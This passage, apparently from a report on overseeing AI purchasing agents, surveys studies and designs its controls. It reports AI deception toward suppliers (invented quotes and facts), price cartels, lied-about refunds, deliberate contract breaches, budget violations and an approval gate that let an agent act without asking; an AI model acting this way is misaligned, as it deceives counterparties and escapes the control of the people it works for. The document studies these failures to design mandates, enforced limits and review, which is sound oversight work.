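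The employees with weaker agents did not notice. Employees saw the results of all four runs and rated deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, both close to the midpoint. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A survey of 28 people could have missed a mild preference, but it showed no sign of the complaints that would normally prompt someone to investigate.

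A sense of fairness is therefore a poor test of a deal. Reviewers need evidence from outside the negotiation, such as a second quote, last year's price or an estimate of the supplier's costs. Quotes for boxes are easy to get, so a weaker agent would probably lose less on them than on a second-hand bicycle. It could lose more on a liability cap, which has no market price to compare it with.

Buying a stronger model only partly solves the problem. Liang and Xu paired the best models from three companies in simulated negotiations and measured how they split the combined profit from each deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of that profit as the seller, although it was highly capable by other measures. A company would have to test its agent against the models its suppliers use, and it often won't know which models those are.

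In Project Deal, employees who asked for aggressive negotiation got no measurable benefit either, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. A numerical setting had more effect in Liang and Xu's simulation, where each agent's instructions stated how costly delay would be for each side. Buyers got an average of 71% of the combined profit when delay was much costlier for the seller, and 40% when it was much costlier for the buyer. Reviewers of a mandate should therefore check such settings as well as the price limits.

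Two mistakes that agents made in Project Deal would also matter in business. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A reviewer who checked only the contract terms could have missed that mistake. Another agent, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a recent move to a new home. If an invented fact persuades a supplier, the company could face a misrepresentation claim, much as Air Canada did over its chatbot's false answer.

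### Accepting what the instructions forbid

A price limit is about the simplest instruction a company can give an agent, but some models still violate it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property in a simulation. The buyer's agent was not to exceed its budget, and the seller's agent was not to sell below the wholesale cost. Some budgets were below the wholesale cost, and in those cases the only correct result was no deal.

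The worst performer, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. Six of the nine models stayed under 3% on both measures. All nine are old, and current models would probably have lower rates. Even a 1% rate would mean 40 bad agreements a year for the manufacturer. Software can prevent all of them by comparing the agreed price with the limit, so reviewers shouldn't spend time checking for them.

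Deals within the limit are harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within budget. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the tightest budgets. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Some agents also told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and then paid more than the retail price.

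Suppose the manufacturer sets a ceiling of $1.20 for the boxes, and its agent accepts $1.18 when the supplier would have taken $1.10. The manufacturer overpays by $0.08 a box, or $3,200 a year on 40,000 boxes, yet the contract passes every check against the mandate. The negotiation log shows signs of the mistake, such as the agent revealing the ceiling or accepting without a counter-offer.

Sometimes a reviewer has to do a calculation to see that a deal loses money. In Liang and Xu's simulation, a buyer negotiated the size of an order and the total payment, and could resell each unit for $60. Suppose the buyer expects to sell about 40 units, and a seller offers 60 units for $2,500. An agent that multiplies 60 units by $60 gets revenue of $3,600 and a profit of $1,100. But selling about 40 units would bring in only around $2,400, so the buyer should expect to lose about $100.

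The researchers told every agent to reject deals with an expected loss. In the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a deal that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. Two older models that do not reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, caused most of the failures. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, and in the other 29 the seller charged less than its costs. The agents' messages still sounded confident, so a well-argued justification from an agent cannot replace calculating whether the deal loses money.

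Liang and Xu conclude that companies can monitor the stronger models more lightly. That seems reasonable for orders with a known price and quantity. But their agents received every formula they needed and had to agree on only two numbers. A supply contract with delivery dates and liability is far more complex.

### Contracts that leave out what can go wrong

Newer models did worse on a harder task. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate a simulated catering contract. The customer needed pizza, pasta and soup in each of five deliveries and had $200 to spend. The two sides agreed on prices, quantities and payment dates in ordinary language and could add other clauses. In the harder versions, ingredients spoiled, arrived in smaller amounts than ordered, or changed price.

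The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left one side worse off than no deal would have. These failures were concentrated in the most unpredictable versions. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that lowered its demands as the deadline approached could find better contracts. The stakes were tiny, but valuing a contract over several uncertain weeks is closer to a legal department's work than agreeing on two numbers is.

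None of the agents' contracts contained a contingency clause, such as a reduced payment after a short delivery or a right to end the contract after a breach. The agents added such clauses when the researchers told them to, but the contracts were hardly more likely to work. A playbook that only requires a late-delivery clause could be just as ineffective. The reviewer should check that the clause sets out a workable response to a specific problem, such as only half the boxes arriving.

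Agents often turned down an offer and later accepted a worse one. The final contract does not show this, but a reviewer with the negotiation log can find it by comparing the agreed terms with the best earlier offer. Software could do most of that comparison when the offers differ only in price and quantity.

Sajja and Zimmermann also tested what agents do after signing. They gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with partners that kept their promises as long as the other side did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. As suppliers, the three models broke it first in 16% to 42% of games. Making the contracts easier to keep did not reduce the breaches. A preliminary automated analysis of the agents' reasoning classed about 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

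The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own gain, and the game had no courts and no later deals that a breach could put at risk. When the researchers forbade the agents to be the first to break a contract, or told them that the two sides would deal with each other again, breaches fell to between about 3% and 13%, but the agents earned less. A manufacturer whose agent also handles orders and payments should therefore write "keep existing contracts" into the agent's mandate, and a person should review late payments as well as new deals.

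### When a target conflicts with a rule

Companies give agents targets as they do human staff, and both can meet a target by breaking a rule. In the 2025 simulation by Zhu and colleagues, most sellers were most likely to sell below cost when the buyer's budget was so low that they would otherwise have made no sale. Tests in 2026 found more elaborate conduct.

Many of these tests used Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. According to TechFeed, a model gets $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, bargaining with suppliers and dealing with customers. Its score is the final bank balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

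*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive negotiation, with price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Other developers' models also took part in such schemes. In Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

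The messages to suppliers are the most relevant to purchasing. Inc. quotes one in which Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered exclusively from them and asked for a discount. After getting the discount, it claimed that other distributors had quoted much lower prices. Andon Labs found that the agent had made up those quotes. A real supplier could treat the first message as a promise of exclusivity and the second as a misrepresentation, and the signed contract might not include either.

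This was not visible in the agent's results. Opus 4.6 finished its solo runs with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. A purchasing manager who judged agents by savings would have picked Opus 4.6.

These simulations reward only profit, and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July 2026 round identified the setting as a simulation. They may behave better with real customers and suppliers. But the changes from one Claude model to the next suggest that a company can't rely on last year's tests, so it should retest its agent whenever the vendor replaces the model. The tests should include a case in which the agent can hit its target only by breaking a rule.

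### What a reviewer can see

The table assumes that the deal record includes the contract, the full negotiation log, the mandate in force at the time and any competing quotes. Its last column shows how little a reviewer can learn from the contract alone. The experiments can't show how often a company will encounter each error, because none used real supplier contracts.

| Error | Type | Sign in the deal record | Visible from the contract alone? |
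|---|---|---|---|
| Price or quantity outside the limit | Breach of instructions | The agreed figure is outside the mandate | No |
| Promise the agent had no authority to make | Breach of instructions | The promise is missing from the mandate's permitted list | Partly: the clause is visible, the missing authority is not |
| Acceptance of a false claim of approval | Breach of instructions | The supplier mentions an approval, but the named person never gave one | No |
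| Order that will lose money | Bad bargain | The payment exceeds what the goods are likely to bring in | No |
| Poor price within the limit | Bad bargain | The agent revealed its ceiling, made no counter-offer or ignored a lower quote | No |
| Worse terms than an earlier offer | Bad bargain | The log contains a better offer that the agent turned down | No |
| Missing or useless contingency clause | Bad bargain | The contract has no workable answer to a late or short delivery | Yes |
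| Purchase the company does not need | Bad bargain | Existing stock or another contract covers the same need | No |
| Forbidden type of contract or illegal term | Unlawful term | The deal is unlike the company's usual business, or a figure is below a legal minimum | Usually, if the reviewer knows the law |
| False statement to a supplier | Possible misrepresentation | The agent cites a quote or fact that nobody can find on file | No |
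| Price agreement with a competitor | Unlawful agreement | The agent discusses prices in messages to a competitor | Rarely |
| Deliberate breach after signing | Breach of contract | The agent withholds a payment or delivery that is due | No |

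## Deciding which terms an agent may agree alone

A reviewer who sees only the finished contract will miss most of the errors that agents make. The manufacturer can prevent some of those errors by deciding in advance which terms its purchasing agent may agree alone. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* similarly advises legal departments to settle before launch which actions can proceed automatically, which need approval and which call for escalation. The agent's mandate has to go further and deal with individual clauses, because a supplier can ask the agent for any clause.

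### Adviser, coach or delegate

The manufacturer first has to choose the agent's role. An adviser proposes an offer, and a person decides whether to send it. A coach comments on an offer drafted by a person. A delegate makes the offer on its own.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these roles in a trading game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and tried to gain by swapping them, for example seven red for three green. Everyone played one game with each kind of assistant and could always ignore it. All three assistants used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

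When asked which assistant they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. But groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain in an earlier study. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The paper's abstract describes the delegate's gain as significant, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing three assistants (p = 0.10).

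Zhu and colleagues think people lost some of the benefit by interfering. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, and cut the size of the trade more often than they raised it. With the coach, they stuck to their first decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time. But the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to answer, which left players less time to read the advice.

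This is weak evidence for letting an agent sign contracts. The chips had known values, and no player could promise anything beyond the chips. The main result is also the whole group's gain, while a company cares about its own share. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers did slightly better than those who used the delegate, though the better bargainers may have chosen not to use it. The experiment gives some support for delegating repeat orders with a known value, but it provides very little evidence about indemnities.

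The manufacturer can give its agent different roles for different terms of the same contract. For example, the agent can be a delegate on price and an adviser on exclusivity.

### Limits for each term

A numerical limit works when the number captures most of what the company could lose. The limits below are invented for the packaging agent and would differ for other goods.

| Term | What the agent may agree alone | What a person must decide |
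|---|---|---|
| Price | A fixed price up to $1.12 a box, including delivery | A price that can change later |
| Quantity | Up to the year's forecast, minus boxes already on order | A minimum purchase in later years |
| Duration | Up to 12 months before the company can leave | Anything longer |
| Renewal | Up to 12 months, with notice of 60 days or less | Any other automatic renewal |
| Liability cap | A supplier's cap of at least the contract's yearly value, in playbook wording | A lower cap, new wording, or more liability for the manufacturer |
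| Indemnity | The playbook's indemnity from the supplier, unchanged | Any indemnity from the manufacturer |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | Every case |
| Data use | The standard confidentiality clause, unchanged | Any other use or sharing of data |
| Governing law | A law on the approved list | Any other law |

Price is the easiest term to limit, but only if it is fixed. If the supplier can raise the price whenever paper gets more expensive, a starting price of $1.10 is a poor guide to what the manufacturer will pay. Agents also tend to accept the first price under their ceiling, so the mandate should require a counter-offer or a second quote.

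To agree **quantity** alone, an agent needs a link to the stock system. If the factory uses 800 boxes a week, its forecast for the year is 41,600. An agent without data on the 30,000 boxes already on order could buy another 40,000 and stay within its limit.

The company should measure a contract's duration to the first date on which it can leave without paying. A three-year contract that the manufacturer can end with 30 days' notice commits it for less time than a one-year contract it cannot end early. Renewal can extend a contract past the limit on duration, so the purchasing software should record the notice date as soon as the agent agrees to the terms.

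**A liability cap** sets a maximum amount, and the contract's wording determines which losses that amount covers. If the supplier in the box contract adds that it is not liable for lost production, the cap stays at $44,000, but the manufacturer may recover almost nothing when late boxes stop the packing line.

**An indemnity** is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often from a claim by a third party. Suppose the manufacturer supplies the artwork for its boxes and agrees to indemnify the printer. If a photographer sues the printer for copying a picture, the manufacturer pays. The bill depends on the photographer and the court, so it can't be estimated from the price of the boxes.

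An **exclusivity** clause costs the company whatever it would have saved by buying elsewhere, and nobody knows that amount when the agent signs. The clause can also raise questions of competition law. **Data-use** terms are as hard to price, and data-protection law may require particular clauses.

Limits on **governing law** work better as a list of approved laws than as a number. The agent can accept the manufacturer's home law and a few others that the manufacturer's lawyers know. An unfamiliar law may change the effect of every other clause, including the liability cap.

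The table should be a closed list, so that any term missing from it goes to a person. A list of forbidden clauses would be easier to get around. For example, a supplier that asks for "first refusal on all packaging orders" is asking for something close to exclusivity without using the word. The safest arrangement is a contract template in which the agent can fill in the price, quantity and dates but cannot edit the text.

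### The rest of the mandate

A mandate also needs rules about how the agent behaves, many of which come straight from the errors in the trials:

> This mandate covers packaging and ends on 31 March. If a supplier will not deal within the limits, end the negotiation or pass it to the packaging buyer. Do not treat a supplier's claim that someone here has approved a term as approval. Do not mention other quotes, our stock or our plans unless the facts are on file and the buyer has cleared them. Keep to existing contracts and pay on time. Only the head of purchasing and the legal department together may change this mandate.

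The end date forces someone to review the limits when prices have moved. The last sentence stops the packaging buyer, who wants the deals, from raising the ceiling alone.

### Why value is a poor trigger

Many companies send a contract for review only when its value passes a threshold, as in most rows of the authority matrix. This rule can miss terms that add risk without raising the contract's value. In the exclusive box deal, the agent grants exclusivity in return for the lower price, and the contract's yearly value falls from $44,000 to $42,000. The deal is now riskier, but it is also further below the $50,000 threshold for review.

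A free trial of forecasting software has a value of zero, even if its terms let the supplier keep the manufacturer's sales data. A $600,000 order of standard steel at the market price needs the chief financial officer's approval, although the manufacturer could probably resell the steel. Value still matters because it shows how much cash the company is committing, but the type of term should be checked first.

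### Totals across linked deals

An agent can run hundreds of negotiations at once, and each may start with the full limit. If it signs twelve packaging contracts for $40,000 each, every contract is below the buyer's $50,000 threshold, but together they commit the manufacturer to $480,000. Employees sometimes split deals deliberately to stay under a limit, and an agent can do the same by accident if each negotiation runs separately.

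Small concessions add up too. Suppose the agent agrees to pay 1,000 suppliers in 10 days instead of 45 in return for a discount, and each supplier sells the manufacturer $30,000 of goods a year. Each trade may be sensible, but together they require the manufacturer to find about $2.9 million in cash ($30 million × 35/365).

The mandate needs running totals for each supplier, type of goods and month, and a limit on how often the agent may make the same concession. The software should set aside the money for each offer when the agent makes it. If it waits until a supplier accepts, the agent could make ten offers that each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it, and all ten suppliers could accept.

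### How easily the company can get out

Deloitte includes decisions that a business cannot reverse among the main dangers of AI agents. A high price on a single order costs a manufacturer money once, and it can buy elsewhere next month. But a three-year exclusivity agreement binds the manufacturer for the full term, and it cannot take back sales forecasts it has shared with a supplier.

An agent can therefore have more freedom where the company can cancel the contract cheaply. The ten-day cancellation clause described earlier might justify a higher spending limit, provided someone reads the contract in time, but it would not justify letting the agent share data.

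For terms that need a person, the gate belongs before the offer goes out, because the supplier's acceptance may already bind the company.

Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which software would hold the agent's proposed deal for a set time and release it unless someone objected. This "veto window" would keep routine deals moving, but it treats silence as consent. It would be a bad way to handle exclusivity, because a deal could go through unreviewed while the reviewer was on holiday.

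### When a review pays for itself

Even with good limits, the agent will pass some deals to a person, and the manufacturer has to decide which others are worth reading. Four numbers give a first answer:

- p is the chance that the deal contains a harmful term.
- L is the loss if it does.
- d is the reviewer's detection rate.
- c is the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer prevents a share d of it, so a review pays when **p × L × d > c**. This assumes that the reviewer sees the deal before it binds the company and can have the term removed.

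A review costs the manufacturer $90. Suppose its reviewers catch 60% of harmful terms, so d = 0.6. The chances and losses here are also invented:

| Deal | p | L | Expected loss (p × L) | Saving from review (p × L × d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reorder | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10 | $6 |
| Mid-sized contract | 2% | $15,000 | $300 | $180 |
| Exclusive deal with an uncapped indemnity | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |

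Reviewing the reorder costs more than it saves, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $10. The exclusive deal is worth reviewing even if the reviewer catches only one harmful term in 200, because that still saves $100 on average.

Whether the mid-sized contract is worth reviewing depends on how many harmful terms the reviewer catches. Review breaks even when $300 × d = $90, or d = 0.30, so a reviewer who catches fewer than three harmful terms in ten costs the company more than they save on these contracts. The 60% catch rate is only an assumption, and a company that has never tested its reviewers can't know whether they catch more than 30%.

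By the same calculation, a review after signing saves less. If the company can recover only half the loss by then, the saving on the mid-sized contract falls from $180 to $90, which barely covers the cost of the review.

Suppose the manufacturer's 4,000 agreements consist of 3,000 reorders, 950 mid-sized contracts and 50 exclusive deals. Reviewing all the reorders would cost $270,000 and save $18,000. Reviewing the other 1,000 agreements would cost $90,000 and save $771,000. It would take 750 of the reviewers' 1,400 hours, so they could spend longer on the exclusive deals and still read a sample of the reorders.

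Of the four numbers, p is especially hard to estimate when harmful terms are rare. If 0.5% of reorders contain one, a lawyer who reads 200 past reorders has about a 37% chance of finding none. Trying a range of values is better than trusting one estimate. For the mid-sized contract, review is worth its cost at any p above 1%.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it can give too little weight to a rare, very large loss. Suppose a term has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing the manufacturer $10 million. The expected loss is $100 and a review saves $60 on average, so under the rule nobody should read the deal. But across 4,000 such deals a year, the chance of at least one $10 million loss is about 4%, which is a high risk for a company that the loss would bankrupt. Reading all 4,000 deals isn't possible, so it is better to bar the agent from accepting the term, which costs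 almost nothing per deal.

This calculation doesn't apply to legal duties. A company can't skip a sanctions check just because the expected fine is less than $90. Software can usually compare every supplier with the sanctions list, but a person has to deal with the matches.

The rule also treats p as fixed, but p may depend on which deals are reviewed. If suppliers learn that nobody reads reorders, some will put their worst terms there. Reviewing reorders would become worth the cost if p rose from 0.5% to 7.5%. Reading 100 randomly chosen reorders a year costs $9,000 and means suppliers and deal owners can't be sure that a bad term will go unnoticed.

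Finally, c includes more than the reviewer's time. The supplier may withdraw a good offer because of the delay, and a nervous reviewer may refuse an acceptable deal.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

A limit in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it, and some models in the trials went over budget. The manufacturer therefore needs software outside the agent that can block a deal that exceeds the limit.

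Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe such a design. Every action that matters passes through a separate layer of software, which has four possible responses. Applied to the manufacturer, they might work like this:

- **Allow:** the agent offers $1.10 a box, and the software sends the offer.
- **Block:** the agent tries to order from a supplier on the sanctions list, and the software stops it.
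- **Sanitize:** the agent drafts an offer for 60,000 boxes, and the software cuts it to the permitted 41,600.
- **Escalate:** the draft contains an exclusivity clause, and the software holds it until a lawyer decides.

The software can safely cut a quantity only before the offer goes out. If it changes a deal the supplier has already accepted, the two companies will have different versions of the contract.

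In this design, some approval gates are mandatory and others apply only when the agent asks for help. The manufacturer should make the gate mandatory for every term that needs a person's approval, because an agent that sees nothing wrong won't ask, as the onion contract in Project Vend showed. The design also prevents the AI that coordinates the agents from widening its own limits, because someone else must authorise any change to them.

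Ordinary code can compare a price with a ceiling or check that nobody has edited a template. Spotting promises of exclusivity in chat messages usually takes a language model, which will miss some of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia accept that such checks are probabilistic. They ran a prototype of their design 150 times, but a script approved every request for human review. The runs tested whether the software could stop an agent until it had approval, but not whether a person would make good decisions about the requests.

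Another advantage of enforced limits is that the agent doesn't need to know them. Its instructions can give a target of $1.05 while the software holds the ceiling of $1.12. A supplier can't persuade the agent to reveal a number it has never received. The software must check each acceptance before it goes out, since the agent may try to accept $1.15.

The software can't control what an agent agrees through other channels. If the agent has its own email account, it can promise exclusivity there, and the payment system will receive only an invoice for boxes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report on AI safety organised by Singapore, list ten principles for managing agents. One is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The packaging agent needs to message suppliers through the controlled system, but it doesn't need a general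 email account or the power to sign contracts. The principles also include interruptibility. Stopping a negotiating agent should also withdraw its open offers, because a supplier could otherwise accept one after the agent has stopped.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment systems have begun to enforce limits of this kind. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard, in September 2025, and work on it now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in. AP2 uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what an agent may buy or pay. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* uses the original names, Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces them with a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money.

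Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone has chosen the exact order, while a closed one approves a particular order. Suppose the packaging buyer wants 9,600 boxes from either of two suppliers for at most $10,800, and doesn't want to wait for the result:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate with the two suppliers and the boxes, and an open Payment Mandate with the maximum amount.
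2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows both to the buyer. The buyer confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs the mandates. They include the agent's digital key, so that only this agent can use them, and should expire as soon as practical.
3. The agent puts together an order with one of the suppliers. The supplier sends back a signed checkout with the goods and price.
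4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. A cryptographic fingerprint ties them to it, so a change to the order would show.
5. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment against the buyer's limits. If it passes, this company releases a token that can pay for the order.
6. The supplier checks the order against the open Checkout Mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the money.
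7. The supplier and the processor issue signed receipts, which both sides can use as evidence in a dispute.

An order for $11,500 would fail at step 5, however persuasive the supplier had been. If the supplier can't tell whether an order meets the buyer's conditions, it can send the deal back for the buyer to approve directly. AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting more open mandates until it learns that the previous attempt failed, which reduces the risk of buying the same boxes twice.

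The checks cover only some commercial terms. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on terms including the merchant, the items, the amount, a total budget, repeat payments and the payment date, but none on liability, indemnity, exclusivity or governing law. Companies can define new types of limit, but they must also specify how software will test them. Such a test is easy to specify for a contract length in months but hard for an indemnity in free text.

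The supplier also does the checking at step 6, even though it wants the sale. A dishonest supplier could ignore the limit on goods, and the buyer would have to rely on the signed records in a dispute. AP2 helps ensure that an agent pays the right party no more than the permitted amount, but the manufacturer still needs a separate gate for the contract itself.

### Approval gates in current products

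Many companies will rely on the permission checks built into the agents they buy. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Where the product allowed it, they connected the agents to email accounts or folders set up for testing. They tried each permission setting, then withdrew access to see whether the agent lost it.

The products had three basic kinds of gate: some asked the user about each action, some let an AI reviewer decide, and some let the user allow or block a type of action in advance. One product had no gate that the user could set.

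| Product | Who approved actions | Limit on the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user, and sometimes an AI reviewer | The AI could approve an action even under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Old sessions kept their access to folders |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody, for actions in its remote browser | No permission settings for that browser |
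| Codex | The user by default, or an optional AI reviewer | The AI reviewer applied to every tool in the session |

The result for the Claude chatbot matters most to a company that relies on a human approval step. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created a draft without asking, and the technical log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could stop it only by removing the chatbot's access to the tool. A draft is not binding, and the test did not show the chatbot sending an email without permission. But a manager who chose that setting would have believed that a person approved every draft.

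Claude Cowork users could grant access to a folder but could not find a way to revoke it inside the app. A new session started without the permission, but reopening the old session restored it. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be an old negotiation that still runs under last year's price ceiling.

A company has to check every route an agent can take to the same action. For example, ChatGPT in chat mode asked before using a connected Gmail account, but in agent mode it could reach Gmail through its remote browser without asking.

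These were small tests of general-purpose agents doing simple tasks. The researchers could not see the products' internal code, and the vendors may have changed the products since. Specialist purchasing software may have better approval gates, but the tests are a good reason not to assume that a setting does what its name suggests.

Research prototypes don't offer a ready-made way to limit what an agent may agree alone. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforced limits through fixed code or by asking the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code worked.

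The manufacturer can run a similar test before its agent deals with real suppliers. An employee plays a supplier and asks for a price above the ceiling, an exclusivity clause and an early payment, first in the negotiation chat and then by any other route the agent can use. The employee then withdraws the agent's permission to buy and tries again, including in a negotiation that was already open. If any of these requests gets through, the manufacturer should fix the gate before the agent goes live.

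## Carrying out the legal and compliance review

When the software's limits work, the deals that exceed them go to the manufacturer's two reviewers. Suppose the box supplier makes its offer again for next year: $1.05 a box instead of $1.10, in return for three years of exclusivity. This time the agent cannot accept, so the software holds the draft and sends it to the legal department with the agent's summary:

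> The new price saves 4.5%, or $2,000 a year, and is the lowest of three quotes. The supplier would like a three-year preferred relationship. The other terms are standard. I recommend approval before the offer ends on 10 March.

The saving is correct, but most of the rest is wrong or misleading. The review that finds these problems has seven steps: intake, sorting by risk, comparison with the playbook, legal reading, compliance checks, decision and record. An exclusive deal like this one might take three hours to review instead of the usual 45 minutes, so fifty a year would take reviewers 150 hours.

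### Intake

At intake, the reviewer decides whether the file is complete enough to review. It should contain five things:

| Part of the file | What it reveals about the box deal |
|---|---|
| The full terms, with every document they refer to | Orders are subject to the terms of the supplier's online portal, which nobody attached |
| Departures from the playbook | The damages cap has fallen, though the agent called the other terms standard |
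| The negotiation record | The agent told the supplier that "three years should be fine" |
| The reason for escalation | The draft contains an exclusivity clause |
| The sources behind the agent's claims | Only two of the three quotes are on file |

The agent's message to the supplier is the most urgent problem, because the supplier could treat it as agreement. The reviewer writes to the supplier the same day to say that the company hasn't agreed to anything yet. She also asks the packaging buyer about the missing quote, and he phones the third supplier, which offers the same boxes at $0.95.

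The portal terms are easier to overlook. Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* warns that lawyers can spend weeks negotiating a software contract, and an administrator can then switch on a feature under separate terms the lawyers never saw. A review tool can find conflicts between the documents it is given, but a person has to ask whether there are other documents.

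Intake fails when a reviewer starts work on whatever arrived. She may then approve a contract whose most expensive clause is on a website.

### Why the agent's summary is not enough

The agent that wrote the summary also negotiated the deal, so a mistake it made in the negotiation will probably appear in the summary as fact. Project Vend's agent, for example, wrongly claimed to have signed a contract.

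A reviewer who trusts such a summary may never open the document that would expose an error in it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with briefs that contained wrong figures. When reviewers knew the drafter's true error rate of 30%, they looked up at least one source in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told a false rate of 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the error, the reviewer corrected it. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the percentages may not apply to lawyers, but a lawyer also can't correct an error in a clause she hasn't read.

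Highlighting the relevant passages for reviewers seems to work better than summarising them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) cites an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlights cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. In the paper's own trial, which covered debt cases in which the defendant never responded, an assistant that highlighted and cited the court documents made people faster and more accurate. These cases need much the same checks each time, so the result probably applies better to comparing a contract with a playbook than to judging an unusual clause.

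The manufacturer can keep the agent's summary as an index to the file. Each claim should link to the clause, message or quote that supports it. The software should mark any claim without a link as unsupported, as it would have done with "lowest of three quotes".

### Sorting by risk

The reviewer next decides who should read the deal and how closely. She needs the authority matrix, the list of changed terms and anything new about the supplier.

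If a draft departs from the playbook in one place and the playbook gives an acceptable fallback, one reviewer can answer in a few minutes. New wording on liability, indemnity or exclusivity needs a full legal review. A new supplier, a new owner or a new use of data also needs a compliance review. The box deal needs both legal and compliance review because a holding company bought the supplier in January. The head of purchasing will also need to review it if the exclusivity clause stays in the draft.

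The usual mistake in choosing a review route is to consider only the clause that triggered the escalation. The software stopped this draft because of its exclusivity clause, but a reviewer who read only that clause would miss the lower damages cap. The deal owner shouldn't choose the route, because he has a reason to pick the quickest one.

### Comparing the draft with the playbook

For this step, the reviewer or her software takes each playbook rule in turn and looks for the matching text. The comparison for the box contract could look like this:

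| Subject | Playbook | Supplier's draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | None without approval | All packaging, for three years | Departure |
| Damages cap | At least the contract's yearly value | Three months' payments, or $10,500 | Departure |
| Late delivery | A refund, and the right to buy elsewhere | No clause | Missing |
| Sales forecasts | Only to fill our orders | To "provide and improve" the supplier's services | Unclear |
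| Payment | 45 days | 45 days | Match |

The reviewer then decides which departures matter. A good playbook helps by including instructions for when the other side refuses the preferred wording. Under a sample playbook in *Contract Review Comparison*, published by Ivo, which sells review software, the lawyer rejects every indemnity in a non-disclosure agreement. If the other side insists, the lawyer escalates, but in some countries, including France and Germany, she may accept an indemnity limited to direct damages that a court has finally awarded.

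AI systems often find the relevant clause but miss a detail in it. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) gives examples in which a clause sets too few days, or a contract meets only one of a rule's two conditions. Models also fail to notice when a required statement is missing. In the box contract, a tool that checked only whether a damages cap exists would mark the rule as met.

LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, ranked its own product above the leading general models. An AI judge chose the winners, and no lawyers did the same reviews for comparison. LegalOn's product also checked each rule separately, while the other models received all the rules at once. This difference may explain much of the gap. Any company can copy the method by asking its tool one narrow question at a time.

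The tool also needs to be able to mark a clause as ambiguous, because requiring a yes or no answer will hide the clauses that most need a lawyer. In a compliance-review task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the AI returns an overall verdict, a list of violations with quoted evidence, and a separate list of clauses too ambiguous to rule on. The forecast clause belongs on that last list.

### How AI review compares with lawyers

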